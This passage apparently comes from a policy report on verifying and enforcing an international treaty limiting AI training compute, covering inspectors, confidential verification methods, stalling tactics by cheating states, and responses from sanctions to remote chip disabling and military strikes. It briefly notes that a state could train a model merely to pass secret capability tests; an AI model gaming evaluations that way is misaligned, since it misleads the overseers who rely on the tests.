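The three terms in brackets are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Under the slower rates that Rahman assumes for a strict treaty, it is about two years. A 10^26 FLOP run needs about 21,000 H100s to finish in four and a half months, but only about 3,900 to finish in two years. Limits on research could therefore help a cheat use a site too small for satellites to find reliably. But the site would have to stay secret for longer, which gives informants and inspectors more time to find it. Slower research would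 also leave the cheat with a less capable model than it could otherwise have trained.

The political objection may be more serious. *Introducing Plan A* argues that some cheap measures could slow the fall in training costs, but that stopping it completely might require measures that seem authoritarian or a general slowdown in economic progress. Governments would have to decide which mathematics and engineering people may publish, and monitor researchers who have broken no rule about chips. Many advances that make training cheaper also make useful models cheaper to run, so blocking them would harm many people outside frontier laboratories.

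Plan A treats the agreement as temporary and would use it to make AI safe before a dangerous model can be trained on hardware that a university might own. That seems more realistic than expecting inspectors to find ever smaller sites indefinitely, but the treaty's success then depends on how quickly safety research progresses. If the research takes longer than planned, the parties will have to choose between a treaty they can no longer verify and much more intrusive controls on their own citizens.

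## Who inspects, and what follows a suspected violation

Satellites, power meters and informants supply evidence, but somebody has to collect it, decide what it proves and act on it. Researchers have written much less about those steps than about detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, end their analysis once inspectors find a violation, and do not specify what response would deter one.

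### Who does the inspecting

States have checked compliance with arms control treaties by inspecting each other, by giving the job to an international agency, or by relying on their own satellites and spies.

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left it (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A later treaty, New START, allowed each country 18 inspections a year of the other's long-range nuclear forces. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

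New START expired in February 2026 with no successor expected, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), an arms control research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The centre counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. A chip treaty with independent verification would therefore revive a practice governments have largely abandoned.

International agencies inspect on behalf of many states. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors. Neither agency can force its way into a building. In 1993 the IAEA, acting partly on intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection of suspected nuclear sites in North Korea.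 North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union checked limits on missiles with their own satellites and promised not to interfere with each other's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten promises of non-interference and seven bans on concealment in a database of arms control agreements. All 17 were in treaties between two states. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would apply both rules to every party. A state that disguised a data centre's cooling plant to fool satellites would be breaking the treaty, however it used the chips inside.

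A state can gather intelligence without anyone's consent, but other states have little reason to trust it. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that American intelligence agencies wrongly believed to be active. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq were reporting at the time that they had found no evidence of a revived bomb programme.

| Arrangement | Precedents | Main advantage | Main weakness |
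|---|---|---|---|
| Each side inspects the other | INF Treaty, New START | Each government trusts its own inspectors | Visits stop when relations break down |
| An international agency inspects | IAEA, OPCW | A suspect finds it harder to dismiss the findings as a rival's politics | The agency depends on consent and on its members' votes |
| Each state uses its own intelligence | Missile treaties of the 1970s | It needs no permission | It rarely sees inside buildings, and small states have little of it |

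Who inspects has usually depended on the number of parties to the treaty. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* reports that states inspected each other under 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms (95 per cent) in two-party treaties, but under 53 per cent of those in treaties with more parties. Hundreds of states can't easily arrange to inspect one another, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built agency for an AI treaty with many parties. *Who Watches?* recommends starting with government oversight of laboratories while states prepare for an international inspectorate.

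A chip treaty would probably need a mixture of inspection arrangements. The United States and China would each want their own inspectors inside the other's largest data centres, while Malaysia or Singapore might prefer visits from an agency to visits from both countries. Scher and colleagues' draft combines all three arrangements. It creates an agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and both countries also run their own verification, using their intelligence services and everything the agency collects.

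### Finding and keeping inspectors

Inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework whose most demanding level adds destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The framework's designers considered this level not yet feasible.

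The lower the treaty's power threshold for data centres, the more inspection work it would require. The IAEA averages about 2.3 verification activities per facility a year. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. At the IAEA's rate, these would need roughly 800 to 3,000 checks a year, no more than the IAEA carries out now. The 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would need 23,000 to 69,000.

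Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect pay to be a problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have few better-paid alternatives, but AI companies would want to hire a chip treaty's inspectors. Paying 100 specialists $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about the price of 3,200 H100s in 2025. The parties could easily afford this if they were willing to abandon the usual international pay scales. An agency would also need many technicians, at much lower cost, to read serial numbers and witness power measurements.

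Turnover is another difficulty. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. An AI inspector might also leave to join one company after seeing its competitors' data centres. Banning such moves for a year or two would protect the competitors but make recruitment harder.

The OPCW's inspection procedures date from 1997 and still largely work, because chemical weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures continually. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the agency could lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

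### Checking compliance without learning secrets

Inspections can expose a state's weaknesses, so inspectors need ways to check compliance without learning other sensitive information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means. At a military data centre, the host could cover screens and labels while inspectors counted the racks and opened a few at random.

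Inspectors can use a device that reveals less than they would see for themselves, such as the neutron detectors that distinguished between types of Soviet missile. The host will worry that the device records too much, and the inspectors will worry that the host has tampered with it. One remedy is for the two sides to build a batch of identical devices together, choose one at random to use, and let each side take apart some of the others to check them.

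Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that computers can protect secrets better than human inspectors. Inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can read every byte of a program to confirm that it keeps only the agreed result. Nvidia's chips already offer protected execution, which can run such a program on private data. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from a great power, because its designers did not plan for such an attacker.

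For the most sensitive cases, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Like the trusted cluster for re-execution, it would check a state's records against hashes collected earlier, perhaps by the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, and release only the verdict. The inspectors could also keep their tests secret, because a state that had seen them could train a model merely to pass, and because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information.

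The two sides may not agree on any one computer to trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes that several different computers repeat the same work, so that each side can rely on the ones it trusts and both sides can compare the results. It also calls for physical monitoring, cutting outside connections and wiping memory.

Verification could also use cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that frontier developers could use such proofs to prove claims about their training runs. The amount of computation required will matter, because these proofs have usually taken far more than the work they certify.

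Some questions are too vague for a mathematical proof, such as whether a program does what its documentation describes. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) presents a system in which an AI model inside a sealed computer reads private code, answers "true" or "false" to questions about it, and signs the answers. A limit on questions keeps the leakage to about 80 bits per session. One version uses a leading commercial model, whose provider sees some of the private data.

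Eighty bits is about ten letters of text, far too little to copy a model but enough to reveal several valuable facts. If a site has up to a million chips, a rival could find the exact number with 20 yes-or-no questions, first asking whether there are more than 500,000 and then halving the range each time. Eighty answers, at one bit each, would reveal four such numbers. The parties should therefore agree in advance on what inspectors may ask as well as how often.

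The treaty's technical body would first have to test Daley's "filterable" reports, which the inspected state could audit, to find out how much a rival could learn by asking repeatedly and combining the answers with other data. Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced this leakage in six limited verification tasks. But an audit could not limit what governments infer from their own satellites and spies.

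Allowing reports to be filtered would conflict with Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires the agency to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Under that rule, a state could protect a secret only by keeping it from the agency.

### From an alarm to a ruling

In the draft, an Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, which can later admit others. The council sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections, and appoints the agency's head for a four-year term, renewable once. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the agency's decisions. The council may invite other parties to join its discussions without a vote.

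Suppose that 10,000 H100s at a declared site stop responding to location checks. The operator says they are in storage during repairs. In the same week, satellite images show a new cooling plant beside a warehouse 200 km away. The warehouse's owner says it is a cold store. Both explanations are plausible, but that many chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. The table applies the draft's procedure to this case, with illustrative times where the draft sets none.

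| Stage | Time allowed | Finished by | How the suspected state can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 36 hours to acknowledge the request, 5 days to explain | Day 5 | Give a vague answer on the last day |
| Further data | None set; 7 days assumed | Day 12 | Say the records are secret or lost |
| Vote on a challenge inspection | None set; 2 days assumed | Day 14 | Block it, if it sits on the council |
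| Access to the warehouse | 24 hours | Day 15 | Reject the proposed inspectors |
| Inspection and tests | None set; 4 days assumed | Day 19 | Restrict access or dispute the results |
| Ruling | None set; 3 days assumed | Day 22 | Block it, if it sits on the council |

If training had started ten days before the alarm, the run would finish on day 19, three days before the ruling. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit, would take the same chips only three days, so it could start on the day of the alarm and finish before the explanation was due. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten seemed too slow for AI, and they acknowledge that five may also be too long.

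A treaty could avoid some of this delay by making the suspected state prove its explanation at once. If the chips really are in storage, the operator should be able to send a random sample to inspectors within 48 hours, as in the return requests described earlier. The treaty could also require an operator to stop suspicious work at a declared site until the operator has explained it. The draft already lets the agency pause a monitored training run that shows worrying capabilities. It also lets officials watch a suspected site during the 24 hours before inspectors enter, and search any person or vehicle that leaves.

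The council's consensus rule is a more serious obstacle, because it would let either the United States or China block a challenge inspection on its own territory and then block a ruling that it had cheated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a source reporting that no state had requested a challenge inspection under the convention by 2021.

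Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hesitate to accuse a country that has a powerful patron. They propose that certain anomalies in the monitoring data, such as 1,000 chips failing to report for a week, should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to make an accusation. Setting such a trigger would be difficult, because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and a few cut cables could use up many of them.

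*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that cheats will claim malfunctions if inspectors readily accept that excuse, but that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every technical fault as cheating. It proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that must end in a finding of either error or malice. The operator in the example might first provide the stored chips' serial numbers, then the repair records, and finally the chips themselves.

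Daley suggests that a panel both sides trust could answer sensitive technical questions. It would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep its methods confidential. A similar panel could report on a suspected violation even if one government blocked a formal ruling, and other states could then decide for themselves whether to act.

The suspected state may also refuse to cooperate. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that a refusal shows guilt once engineers have removed every legitimate objection to the check. The strength of this evidence depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose one suspect in ten is cheating, and cheating states refuse 90 per cent of the time. If half of the honest suspects also refuse, to protect military secrets, a refusal raises the chance of cheating only from 10 to 17 per cent. If a check reveals so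 little that only 5 per cent of honest suspects refuse, the chance rises to 67 per cent. Checks that protect secrets therefore make refusals stronger evidence of cheating, although a one-in-three chance of error would still be far too high to justify an attack.

### Choosing a response

If the council in the draft found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Daley wants the parties to agree on the consequences in advance and to start with mild ones, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access. The table adds two measures that depend on control of the chips.

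| Response | Who can impose it | How fast it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection | The agency or a rival, if the suspect consents | Days | Too mild to deter cheating |
| Loss of chips and servicing | The states that supply them | Months to years | The target builds its own industry faster |
| Sanctions | Any state, or the UN Security Council | Months to years | Economic harm on both sides, and retaliation |
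| Remote disabling | Whoever controls the chips' permission to run | Minutes to days | An error or a hacker stops lawful work |
| Sabotage or attack | States with the military or cyber forces | Hours to weeks, after long preparation | The wrong target, or war |

More inspection suits ambiguous cases, because an innocent state loses little and can clear its name. By itself, though, it is a weak deterrent. If a state that is caught loses only a tenth of what it would gain by cheating undetected, the chance of detection must exceed 91 per cent before the state can expect to lose by cheating.

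Sanctions hurt more but work slowly. The UN first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept broad limits on the programme until 2015. The United States and China can both veto UN sanctions against themselves. Either could still impose its own sanctions on the other, but at a high cost to its own companies. A threat of sanctions over an ambiguous finding would therefore not be very credible.

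Remote disabling is the only peaceful response in the table that could reliably stop a short training run before it finished. But engineers would have to build it into the chips beforehand, and Chinese-made chips would not have it unless China agreed. Chinese regulators already suspect Nvidia's chips of containing such a function. If chips stopped whenever they missed their location checks, a cut cable could cause a false alarm and shut down a hospital's computers. Requiring both governments to approve each shutdown would prevent abuse but give the violator a veto.

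The draft allows sabotage and attack as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. A party with credible evidence could act without the council's approval, and the council would review the action afterwards. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate or treat such an attack as a provocation.

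A nuclear power whose data centres had just come under missile attack would probably not keep that promise. The draft also presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so accusers would not have to prove intent. That would save time, but a training run just above 10^24 FLOP, smaller than those used to train some models that anyone could download in 2025, could give legal grounds for an attack if the attacker judged it necessary and proportionate.

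An attack may also achieve little. If training has finished, the developer may have copied the weights elsewhere. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then began a larger, secret nuclear programme. Scher and colleagues would accept some risk of war because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. Governments that think this unlikely would consider an attack on a nuclear power far more dangerous than the training run.

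### Refusing chips without a treaty

Supplier states can impose one of these penalties without a treaty, by refusing to sell. They don't need an inspectors' report, and the target can't veto their decision. They can reverse a mistaken refusal, though they will have lost some sales. Companies can act faster than governments, as Nvidia did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS blacklisted it. Suppliers can also withhold parts and repairs from the factories where the target makes its own chips.

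Suppliers still need to know which buyers to refuse. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their checks on exported chips only detect violations, so officials must investigate each suspicion and act on those they confirm. They add that using the checks for export controls would also test them for a later treaty.

Refusing to supply chips has limited effect because the target keeps the chips it already has. Chips rarely fail, so these would keep working for years. The roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025 could in principle complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about two weeks. Each refusal also gives China another reason to expand its own production. Once that production meets its needs, refusing to supply chips will hurt only countries that cannot make their own.

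Refusing to sell chips is also one-sided, because China can restrict raw materials but cannot cut off American companies' chips in the same way. Export controls therefore do nothing to assure Beijing that Washington is limiting itself. A treaty could instead give China easier access to foreign chips in return for admitting inspectors, and withdraw that access if China cheated. The offer becomes less valuable to China each year as Huawei's chips improve.
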